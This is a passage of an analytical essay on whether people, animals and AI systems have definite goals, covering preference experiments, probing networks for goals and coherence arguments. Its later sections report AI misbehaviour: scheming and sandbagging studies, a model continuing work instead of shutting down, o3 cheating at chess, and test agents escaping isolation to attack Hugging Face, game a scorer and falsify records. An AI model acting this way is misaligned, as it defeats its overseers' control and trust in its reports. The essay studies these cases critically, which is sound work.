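Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants saw a line on a graph and chose a position on it, which set how many points went into a red account and how many into a blue one. The slope of the line determined how many points they had to give up in one account to add one to the other. The computer then picked an account at random, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, each participant received 25 cents a point for one round.

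Few people are perfectly consistent, so Choi and colleagues measured how far each person's budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. Ben's contradiction disappears if we treat his €12 as €9, so he would score 0.75, and Ruth would score 1. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 simulated people who chose at random. About 23 per cent of the real participants had no contradictions, and 45 per cent scored above 0.95, a common threshold for being close enough to consistent. In an earlier experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made twice as many choices.

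The participants clearly weren't choosing at random, but a high score doesn't require much of a preference. Someone who puts everything in the blue account every time scores 1, even though in many rounds they would have got more points from the red account, which was just as likely to pay. To detect choices like these, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. They also point out that people may be consistent because they follow a simple rule, in which case the preference their choices reveal may not be their real one.

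Among people who managed their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher in the experiment went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after allowing for income and education. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores measure decision-making ability. If they are right, a low score may show that someone is bad at getting what she wants, not that she has no definite wants. Their claim that choices which no utility function fits "cannot be considered purposeful" seems too strong, since more than three-quarters of the participants contradicted themselves at least once, and most of them were presumably still trying to win money.

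### Values in a monkey's brain

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for signs that the brain computes values. They offered monkeys different amounts of two juices and recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes. If a monkey is as likely to choose one drop of grape juice as three drops of apple juice, then a drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. Some neurons' firing tracked the value, measured in this way, of one of the juices on offer, and other neurons' firing tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. The firing didn't depend on which side of the screen the juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it.

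In later work they found that these neurons responded to a juice in the same way regardless of the other juice on offer. In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa and other colleagues showed that electrically stimulating the area could change which juice a monkey chose. So there is good evidence that monkeys choose between juices by comparing values, and no strong reason to think that humans never do the same. But the neurons also adjust to the range of amounts on offer, so a given firing rate doesn't represent a fixed value. A common scale for two juices also doesn't imply that a person has one for her career and her children.

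### Choosing one bet and pricing the other

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment in which people's preferences depended on how they were asked. One pair of bets was:

- Safe: a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- Risky: a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

Lichtenstein and Slovic had 173 students choose between a safe bet and a risky one in six pairs. The bets in each pair had similar average payoffs, such as $3.95 for the safe bet and $3.94 for the risky one. Later, the students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. 127 of them asked more for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Hardly anyone chose the risky bet and then asked more for the safe one.

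These bets were imaginary, but Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern when people played for money, including gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the finding was not a problem for economics. They paid their participants and tested other explanations, but still found the reversals.

The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the amounts of money, so the $16 counts for more, whereas people choosing between the bets pay more attention to the chance of winning. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that only about a tenth of reversals came from circular preferences. Most came from people pricing the risky bet too high, compared with the sums of money they would choose over it.

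A realist could say that the students really preferred the safe bet and were bad at setting prices, but someone else could say that they really valued the risky bet more and were bad at choosing. The behaviour fits both accounts, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards. Economists face this problem whenever they try to correct a person's choices for error to help them get what they "really" want. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this approach assumes each person contains a rational agent whose preferences would appear once the errors were gone.

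### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people may not notice when they are given the option they rejected. They asked 120 people to pick the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. In some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. In three trials per participant, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

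People noticed the switch at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials. The figure rose to about a quarter when the researchers also counted those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The rest explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. In a later study, people who had accepted the wrong face tended to pick that face when they saw the pair again.

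The experiment is good evidence that people can invent reasons for a choice without knowing it. It's weaker evidence that they have no preferences, because little depended on which stranger's face they picked. People who accept the wrong photograph would still notice a swap that mattered to them, such as another child in place of their own.

Psychologists often conclude from such findings that people construct many of their preferences when asked for them. A constructed preference can still be definite, just as most people have no stored answer to 17 × 24 but should all arrive at 408 when they work it out. With Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, however, two reasonable ways of constructing the answer gave different results, and the students had no further preference that made one of them correct.

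### Is there anything underneath?

The psychologist Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people have no store of beliefs and desires beneath their conscious thoughts, and that the brain improvises each thought using memories of earlier ones. He discusses Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. Readers can argue about what she really wanted, but there is nothing to discover beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks that a real Anna who survived would be in much the same position. If she told a doctor why she had jumped, she would be interpreting herself, as a reader does, rather than reporting a motive she had found inside.

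Chater's view explains choice blindness well, but it doesn't follow that people have no lasting goals. He accepts that people improvise by following precedents, which is why they have stable habits and characters. Suppose a woman has refused meat for thirty years, even when she was hungry or refusing was awkward. She may have made up a new reason each time, but she would still refuse it tomorrow, and she would pay more for a meal without it. She can have a lasting goal in this sense even if no record of it is stored in her mind, just as a glass can be fragile without containing a record of its fragility.

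Chater's argument does count against the idea that a good enough brain scanner could find a person's full set of goals stored in the brain. If a goal is instead a tendency to choose in certain ways, then people have definite goals only in those matters where they would keep improvising the same answer even if the question changed slightly.

### What is a preference?

Philosophers of economics disagree about whether a preference is a tendency of this kind or something in the mind that explains it. In an example from Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice with different preferences, so it seems a preference can't just be a pattern of choice.

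Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that this shows only that economists must take beliefs into account when they describe a person's options. Tony was choosing among the restaurants he thought were open, which didn't include Vesuvio. If we describe the options this way, a preference can still be a pattern in what someone chooses or would choose. But we can no longer tell what Tony chose just by watching where he went.

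Others think preferences are mental states. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold that preferences are as real as electrons and other things scientists can't observe directly. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, takes a preference to be a person's ranking of alternatives by everything that matters to her choice. One argument for his view is that people have preferences about outcomes that nobody can choose alone. For example, a voter can want one party to win, and this explains her vote, but she chooses only how to vote.

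The granularity problem comes up here too. Suppose a man drinks coffee most mornings but tea before a difficult meeting. An economist can make his choices consistent in the same way as the cat's, by splitting "coffee" into "coffee on an ordinary day" and "coffee before a difficult meeting". Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) argues that the descriptions that make choices consistent need not match the person's mental states. The man may have no attitude to "coffee before a difficult meeting" as such. He may just like the taste of coffee and want his hands to stop shaking. Thoma would therefore first find the pattern in his choices and then ask which mental states explain it.

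Guala thinks preferences are dispositions, not behaviour or mental states. These dispositions depend on belief and can have very different causes. In one example, after pepperoni pizza made Tony ill, he refused it three times, first because his stomach turned, then because he remembered being ill, and finally out of habit. Guala counts all three refusals as showing one preference, but on the cognitive-process definition the habitual refusal had no goal.

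In his main argument, Guala compares a person with a committee. A buyer ranks three cars from best to worst on comfort (X, Y, Z), speed (Z, X, Y) and price (Y, Z, X). If he saves effort by choosing, of any two cars, the one that wins on two of the three counts, he prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A three-member hiring committee that votes on candidates two at a time can produce the same kind of cycle, even if each member's ranking is perfectly consistent. The buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut, but the committee's comes from its voting rules, so thinking harder about each candidate wouldn't necessarily help the committee. Since economists apply the same theory to both, Guala concludes that "preference" can't be the name of a psychological state.

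Guala's argument is persuasive about how economists use the word "preference". *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2023) likewise argues that preferences understood as behaviour can explain choices well when many different mechanisms could produce those choices. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, doubts that economics needs an explicit definition of preference. But Guala's argument still allows a human preference to be a mental state, as he accepts it was in the example of Tony and the pizza.

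The dispute affects what we should say about Lichtenstein and Slovic's students. If preferences are patterns of choice, the students had one pattern when choosing and another when pricing, and there was no further fact about their preferences for them to get wrong. If preferences are dispositions, we can say much the same, since a disposition may depend on what triggers it. Only the view that preferences are overall rankings in the mind implies that one of the answers might have been the true one. Even then, the students may have had no ranking of two such similar bets until someone asked.

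### Deciding what to want

People, unlike cats, can make their goals more definite by deciding on them. Dennett's customer had no number of baked beans in mind when he ordered. But if he says "forty", counts them when they arrive and sends back a plate of thirty-eight, he now wants forty beans.

Some writers use "life goal" for the most serious decisions of this kind. A life goal is something a person wants for its own sake and pursues in every part of her life. She looks for better ways to achieve it and tries to stay committed to it. A surgeon who works hard to save her patients, but never asks whether she could save more people in another job or by giving money away, has a career plan rather than a life goal. The definition also excludes someone who mainly enjoys thinking of himself as devoted to a cause.

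Before a person adopts a goal, there may be no fact about which goal she has. A couple who decide to have children may come to see the lost sleep as part of something worthwhile. If they had decided against it, they might have come to value their freedom just as much. Either decision can give them a definite goal that explains and predicts much of what they do over the next twenty years. This is a good reason to think that goals people construct in this way can be real.

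However, adopted goals are often vague. Two people may both resolve to live as well as they can, but one takes this to mean living as long as possible, and so spends the next few decades mainly trying to stay healthy until medicine improves, while the other takes it to mean enjoying each year as it comes. A person can also adopt the goal of doing whatever she would approve of after careful thought. But her conclusion might depend on the order in which she heard the arguments, and if it does, she doesn't yet have a definite goal.

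Even a precise life goal covers only part of what someone does. A woman who has organised her life around writing a great novel has a reason to work every morning and to turn down a demanding job. Her goal doesn't determine whether she buys apples or pears, or how many evenings with her sister she would give up for a better last chapter. If being a good mother is also one of her life goals, she needs a way to weigh the two, and she may work that out only when a deadline falls on her son's birthday. Many people never organise their lives around a goal, and those who do may abandon it when exhausted or ill.

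She could fill some of these gaps by deciding in advance, for example, that birthdays come before deadlines. But she can't do this for every pair of outcomes she might face, and a new decision doesn't show what she wanted before she made it.

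## Can a goal be found inside a neural network?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture of a maze, into an output, such as a move, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights, the fixed numbers that determine how each layer transforms the list it receives. The lists, called activations, change with every input. Researchers can record all the activations, alter any of them and run the network again on the same input, which nobody can do with a human brain.

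This makes networks a good test for the cognitive-process definition. If goals are internal representations that help control action, a network's goals must be somewhere in its weights and activations. They may still be hard to find, because those numbers are unlabelled.

### Reading a network with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose a network plays a game on a board, and its activations for one square are a list *g* of 32 numbers. The researchers want to know whether these numbers indicate which way a box will next leave the square: up, down, left, right or never. For each answer *k*, a linear probe has its own list of 32 weights, *w*ₖ, and computes the score

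*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*,

which means multiplying each weight by the matching activation and adding up the results. The probe gives the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts its 5 × 32 = 160 weights on labelled examples, and the researchers then test it on new ones.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have computed the answer itself, so researchers keep probes small and compare them with probes given only the network's input.

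### A language model among keys and walls

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines probes with tests of behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, grids drawn as text, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. They told the model which square was the goal and asked it to get there in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. The model chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference.

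They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of its moves on these grids were optimal, and 75 per cent of the suboptimal moves went towards the key. On other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed over a useless key. The model picked up that key 67 per cent of the time.

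The figure of 75 per cent is less striking given that, on open ground, two of the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to any given square. Still, the keys seem to have attracted it. The researchers suggest that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, since they explained how keys work and stressed that the model must pick one up before it can open a door. The model's moves could mean that it had a weak goal of collecting keys, or that its only goal was to reach the goal square and it sometimes acted as if it might need a key on the way.

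The researchers trained probes on activations from just before the model's written reasoning and on activations from just after it. Given the activations and a square's coordinates, the probe predicted what was in the square. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was right 39 per cent of the time and a more complex one 76 per cent. The complex probe rarely missed the goal square but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best single prediction of the goal's location was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

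Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. From activations recorded after the reasoning, it got the first move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. From the earlier activations, it got the first five moves all right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent (0.25⁵) for guessing. However, a probe could also beat guessing by learning which sequences are common on these grids, such as several steps in a straight line. The result is better evidence that the model had its next move ready than that it had a long plan.

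The researchers also checked whether the model's bad moves made sense on the map that the probe had read from its activations. On average, about 58 per cent of them did, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map of the grid. But some bad moves will make sense on any inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map did. About 87 per cent of moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the decoded map.

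### A goal, or a belief about where the target is?

The probe decoded the location of the goal square, which is more like a belief about where the target was than a goal. The model had to represent that location to follow its instructions, but it would also have had to do so if the researchers had told it to avoid the square or count the steps to it. The goal would be whatever made the model head towards the square rather than away from it. One way to look for it would be to keep the grid the same and change the instruction. The activations that changed would be candidates for the goal, while those that stayed the same could encode the map.

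The researchers also copied activations from a run on one grid into a run on another, where the two grids differed in the position of the goal or the model. Copying a single layer's activations never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer's activations at once did, but that comes close to showing the model the other grid.

Even if changing one layer had redirected the model, the change could have altered a belief rather than a goal. A driver who comes to believe the shop has moved will drive somewhere else, though she still wants the same groceries.

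### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clouds of random points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then tested whether classifiers could identify each network's task from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a fair test, both linear and more complex classifiers did no better than chance.

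Rajcic and Søgaard explain this by multiple realisability, which means that very different mechanisms can implement the same goal. A tiny network shows how this can make a probe fail. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and that one task requires *ab* = 6 and the other *ab* = −6. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) solve the first task, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) solve the second. If the probe is a linear classifier, it gives each network the score *ua* + *vb* + *c*, with *u*, *v* and *c* fixed. Each pair's average score is *c*, so the probe can't give positive scores to the first pair and negative scores to the second, even though multiplying *a* by *b* would tell them apart.

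The weights determine what a network does, so if networks trained on the two tasks behaved differently, their weights must have differed too. A researcher could have found the difference by running each network on a few points. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the type of classifier they used may explain the failure. Their experiment is good evidence that a simple classifier can't always identify a task from raw weights, but weak evidence that the weights contain no information about the task.

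It is also weak evidence about agents, because these networks sorted points and never acted on anything. On Butlin's account, they had functions but no goals. Multiple realisability is a serious obstacle to building one detector that finds goals in every network, but someone studying a single network can train a probe on that network alone.

Their other argument is that a goal may depend partly on the agent's surroundings. An astronaut who thinks she is flying to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whatever name she has in mind. We may need to know which planet her thoughts are about, and we might not be able to learn that from a record of her brain. This is a problem for anyone who wants to identify goals from internal states alone, but researchers can usually examine the surroundings as well. A second example is a therapist who tells a client that she is really looking for recognition.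 It is less persuasive, because the therapist may have noticed something that is already in the client's mind.

### Changing a network's plan

Game-playing agents can learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found 11 sets of activations that tracked the cheese, and could partly control where the mouse went by altering them. These changes may have altered the network's representation of where the cheese was rather than its goal.

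In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) altered a network's representations of what it was going to do. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network's designers gave it no explicit model of how the board changes, so it wasn't obvious that it could plan.

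Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They took the correct answers from what the network later did. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. The decoded directions usually formed paths from boxes to targets. The paths seemed to grow from both ends, and in some examples the network dropped a blocked route and found a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate.

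To change a plan, they added the probe's weights for an answer *k* to the activations for a square, replacing *g* with *g* + *w*ₖ. This raises the probe's score for that answer by |*w*ₖ|², because

*w*ₖ · (*g* + *w*ₖ) = *w*ₖ · *g* + |*w*ₖ|².

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They then added "never" to squares on the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same changes with random weights of similar size. These are the success rates in per cent:

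| Layer changed | Player's route | Same, random weights | Box's route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 34 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 99 | 28 | 81 | 4 |

The comparison was necessary because the random changes sometimes worked, and their success varied widely between sets of weights. The gap is large enough to show that the network acts on these plans, at least in levels of this kind.

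After these changes, the network used different means but still got its boxes onto the targets, as we would expect of an agent with a goal. However, Bush and colleagues didn't identify a representation of "boxes on targets" as something wanted. Every Sokoban level has the same aim, so the network may never have needed to represent that aim separately from the way it builds plans. On a strict reading of the cognitive-process definition, they found the network's representation of how to reach the outcome but didn't show that it wants the outcome. One could reply that, in such a simple agent, wanting is just building plans that end at the targets and replacing those that fail. The definition allows both readings.

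Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should ground them in behaviour. The Sokoban study largely does this already. It used the network's later moves to define what counted as a plan when training its probes, and it tested each change by checking whether the network behaved differently.

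### Apes, actors and chatbots

People who attribute motives to deployed language models usually rely on what the models do and write. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want a system to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers hadn't worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace's own chimpanzee, Nim, made at most 16 signs in a row, to beg for an orange. When Terrace systematically analysed recordings of Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the chimpanzee without realising it.

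Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on scheming. In one well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on tests, the researchers had trained or instructed the models to give wrong answers, so the models may only have been following instructions.

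A frightening story can also make an ordinary result look like evidence of a hidden motive. A model told both to finish some maths problems and to shut itself down may sometimes carry on with the maths. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. Nobody would infer a dangerous motive if the model wavered between the two. They do accept some claims of misbehaviour, including that OpenAI's model o3 often tried to cheat at chess, because it attempted to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games.

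They also compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. This is a good reason not to infer a model's general goals from one fictional scenario. The comparison is less reassuring when the model has real tools, because a model that stays in a gangster role for a whole task can do real harm.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) approaches the question through interpretationism, a view close to Dennett's. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define the view, whether a system has beliefs, desires and intentions depends on how well they explain its behaviour, and the system doesn't have to be conscious. If one set of desires explains a model's behaviour across thousands of different prompts, an interpretationist has a reason to attribute those desires to the model. But the desires belong at most to the characters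 the model plays if every prompt requires a new set.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) separately examine whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions set by several philosophical theories of representation. But a system could represent the world in detail without being disposed to change it in any particular way.

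### What motivated the agents?

The problem of attributing motives became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

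The investigators relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared, and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. To pass, an agent had to produce a piece of data called a flag. The agents had already worked out how to generate flags without doing the task, which is part of the case for the conclusion. They also believed, wrongly, that the scorer would check how they had got the flags. A stolen flag would therefore have been little use to them, while information about the scorer might have helped them avoid being caught. As with the cat that eats its fill and goes back to the mousehole, an agent that already has something and keeps going is probably after something else.

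The evidence has weaknesses, some of which METR points out. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified some of the record, though only on a small scale. Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a model. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which models changed their answers because of a hint and often didn't mention it. Hundreds of agents agreed, but they weren't all independent, because many had read the same messages.

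Understanding the scorer was also only a means to something else. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to get information for the group, which they wouldn't have done if their only further goal had been a passing score for themselves. Perhaps they wanted the group to succeed, or perhaps they had given up on their own tasks and were helping out of habit.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to rerun the models in similar situations, see complete transcripts and check how often similar incidents occurred in training. Removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes would also help. When rerunning the models, investigators could test the motive directly by telling some of the agents exactly how the scorer works, including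 that it doesn't check where a flag came from. If METR is right, those agents should no longer attempt the attack, and if they still did, investigators would have to look for another motive.

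## Do goals become better defined as an agent becomes more capable?

METR could say only what the attack on Hugging Face "seemed" to be for, and nobody can list everything a cat wants. Perhaps neither the attacker nor a cat is capable enough to have exact goals. On this hypothesis, the word "goal" applies loosely to a cat, less loosely to a person and exactly to an ideally capable agent, much as "the top of the hill" is vague on a gentle rise and exact on a sharp peak. A capable enough machine might then have the complete set of goals that a cat seems to lack.

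### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who took a version of this view in her exchange with Bensinger about cats, has also tried to state it mathematically, to oppose Armstrong's conclusion that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. Her measure of "goal-directed intelligence", *g*, compares how hard it is to describe a goal with how hard it is to pursue that goal as well as the agent does.

Take an agent with policy π, and propose a utility function *U* and a set of beliefs ζ about how the world works. The agent has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if, for some choice of *U* and ζ, every policy π′ that does at least as well as π (judged by *U* and ζ) satisfies

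*C*(π′) ≥ *C*(*U*) + *D*(ζ) + *g*.

*C* is complexity in bits. It counts a program's length and, on a logarithmic scale, the time and memory it needs. *D*(ζ) is a penalty for unusual beliefs, which grows as ζ departs from a standard starting point that treats simple worlds as more likely. Suppose a utility function has a complexity of 300 bits, the penalty for the beliefs is 50, and the least complex policy that does as well as the agent has a complexity of 1,000. Then the agent's *g* is at least 1,000 − 300 − 50 = 650.

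This definition excludes most of the degenerate goals that cause trouble elsewhere. The trivial utility function is about as complex as the policy it restates, so it gives a *g* of about zero. A utility function that values every outcome equally is excluded because a program that does nothing does as well as any other and is only a few bits long. The perverse cat's supposed goal of avoiding the kitchen is excluded for a similar reason, since a cat that just sat still would do better at it. Kosoy's measure therefore builds in the assumption that an agent is good at getting what it wants, which is reasonable for capable agents but is still added by the observer.

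Kosoy conjectures that an agent's utility function is only approximately defined while *g* is finite, and becomes exact as *g* grows without limit. If an agent has a high enough *g* for two rival utility functions, then whatever is best according to one should be almost the best according to the other, with a loss as small as we like. This would rule out the problem with the cat's utopia, where "it wants to chase" and "it wants to catch" imply very different ideal lives.

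The conjecture wouldn't show that the two utility functions are the same because, as a reader objected, different utility functions can share a best policy. Kosoy replied that she aimed to act well according to the unknown utility function, which doesn't require identifying it. She accepts that some differences between utility functions are too small to affect the best policy, and guesses that these differences become negligible as the time period grows.

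More seriously, Kosoy later wrote that she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, though another version might work. Her claim is therefore still unproven. No real agent reaches the limit either. An agent's own policy does as well as the agent itself, so *g* can never exceed *C*(π), which is finite for any machine anyone could build. For real agents, the question is whether the approximation becomes good enough, and how quickly.

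### The money pump

A more familiar argument for the hypothesis is that agents without exact preferences lose out. Suppose a traveller prefers a ticket to Rome to one to Oslo, a ticket to Paris to one to Rome, and a ticket to Oslo to one to Paris. She has €100 and a ticket to Oslo, and she will pay €1 to swap a ticket for one she likes better. A dealer offers her these trades:

| Trade | Ticket afterwards | Money left |
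|---|---|---|
| Start | Oslo | €100 |
| Oslo for Rome | Rome | €99 |
| Rome for Paris | Paris | €98 |
| Paris for Oslo | Oslo | €97 |

She has the ticket she started with and €3 less. After 33 rounds she has a ticket to Oslo and €1. Philosophers call this a money pump. If she knew about all the offers in advance, she might refuse the first, but then she would be turning down a ticket she prefers to her own.

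The general argument is that unless an agent's choices maximise expected utility, someone can lead it into a strategy that is worse in some way it cares about and better in none. By this argument, sufficiently advanced agents will avoid such strategies and therefore behave as if they had a utility function, which would amount to a complete and weighted set of goals.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley objects to the first premise. Writers on AI safety have often called this premise a theorem, and he checked the theorems they cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet their four conditions, but they proved nothing about what happens to agents that violate those conditions. The "Dutch book" results concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem,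 which concerns inferior strategies, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks a capable agent could do without the completeness condition. Someone may have no preference between two things because she is indifferent or because she has what he calls a preferential gap. We can tell these apart by making one option slightly better. If she is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, she will prefer one of them once we add a dollar to it. But if she can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may leave her just as undecided. Ngo's architect, who has no view on how short a nave she would accept, may have such gaps.

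A dealer can try to exploit the gap in her preferences. He offers her the album for her egg and dollar, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer what she has. If he then offers the egg alone for the album, she may accept that too, and she ends up with her egg back and a dollar less. But unlike the traveller, she could refuse either swap without going against her preferences. Thornley suggests a policy of never taking anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Since she gave up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

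He also argues that this policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades. To do that, the policy would have to forbid one option because she likes it less than something she gave up, and leave her only with another she likes even less. By transitivity, she would like both options less than what she gave up. But she would have foreseen this, so she wouldn't have given it up.

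The argument seems right, and it matters here because an agent can follow this policy very intelligently and still have no utility function. Thornley adds that the best recent money pumps for the other three conditions, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness. The philosopher Adam Bales also thinks the argument from exploitation fails, though he finds its failure instructive. He recommends using several models of advanced AI, and thinks asking what goals a system will have, if any, may sometimes matter more than modelling how it makes decisions.

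One can still prove coherence theorems in restricted settings. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) assumes that every action has one certain result and that value depends only on the state at some final time. Two routes to the same final state must then have equal value, which rules out utility functions that reward an agent merely for acting as it does. But a real agent need not care only about the final state.

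### Pressure without proof

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She was answering Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which she accepts. In her example, an airline that charges someone to fly to Paris and then to fly home hasn't exploited them if they wanted the trip.

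Her argument relies on what is inside the agent. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave identically, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agree. Similarly, an agent with conflicting motives may look coherent from outside but still be under pressure to change.

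In another example, a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by switching to one that only allows evening visits. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the one it first had for $5. If it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs one against the other. Grace lists two other pressures towards coherence: designers have reasons to build coherent agents, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

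She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent, and the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences inside it.

Grace's argument is persuasive about conflicts, because the assistant wastes money that it wants to keep, but it is weaker about gaps. She imagines a creature that is undecided about giving any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen for a red one, and expects that reform would lead it to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones. But a creature that follows Thornley's policy loses nothing by staying undecided. If it does settle on twelve, there may have been no earlier fact that made twelve correct rather than eleven or fourteen. It would then have made its goal more definite by deciding, like the couple who decide to have children. Greater capability could therefore give an agent an exact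 goal without showing what it had wanted before.

### Do smarter things look more coherent?

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that the more intelligent something is, the less coherently it behaves, which is the opposite of the hypothesis. He called this the hot mess theory and tested it with 14 volunteers, who all had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five raters ranked the entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing which hypothesis he was testing.

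The raters judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent within each of three groups: living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models. They also thought machine-learning models were far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. The raters largely agreed with each other about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this survey a pilot study and cautions that people may find clever creatures incoherent because they don't understand what those creatures are doing. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but harder to understand. The survey is therefore better evidence of how experts use the word "coherent" than of how coherent the creatures are.

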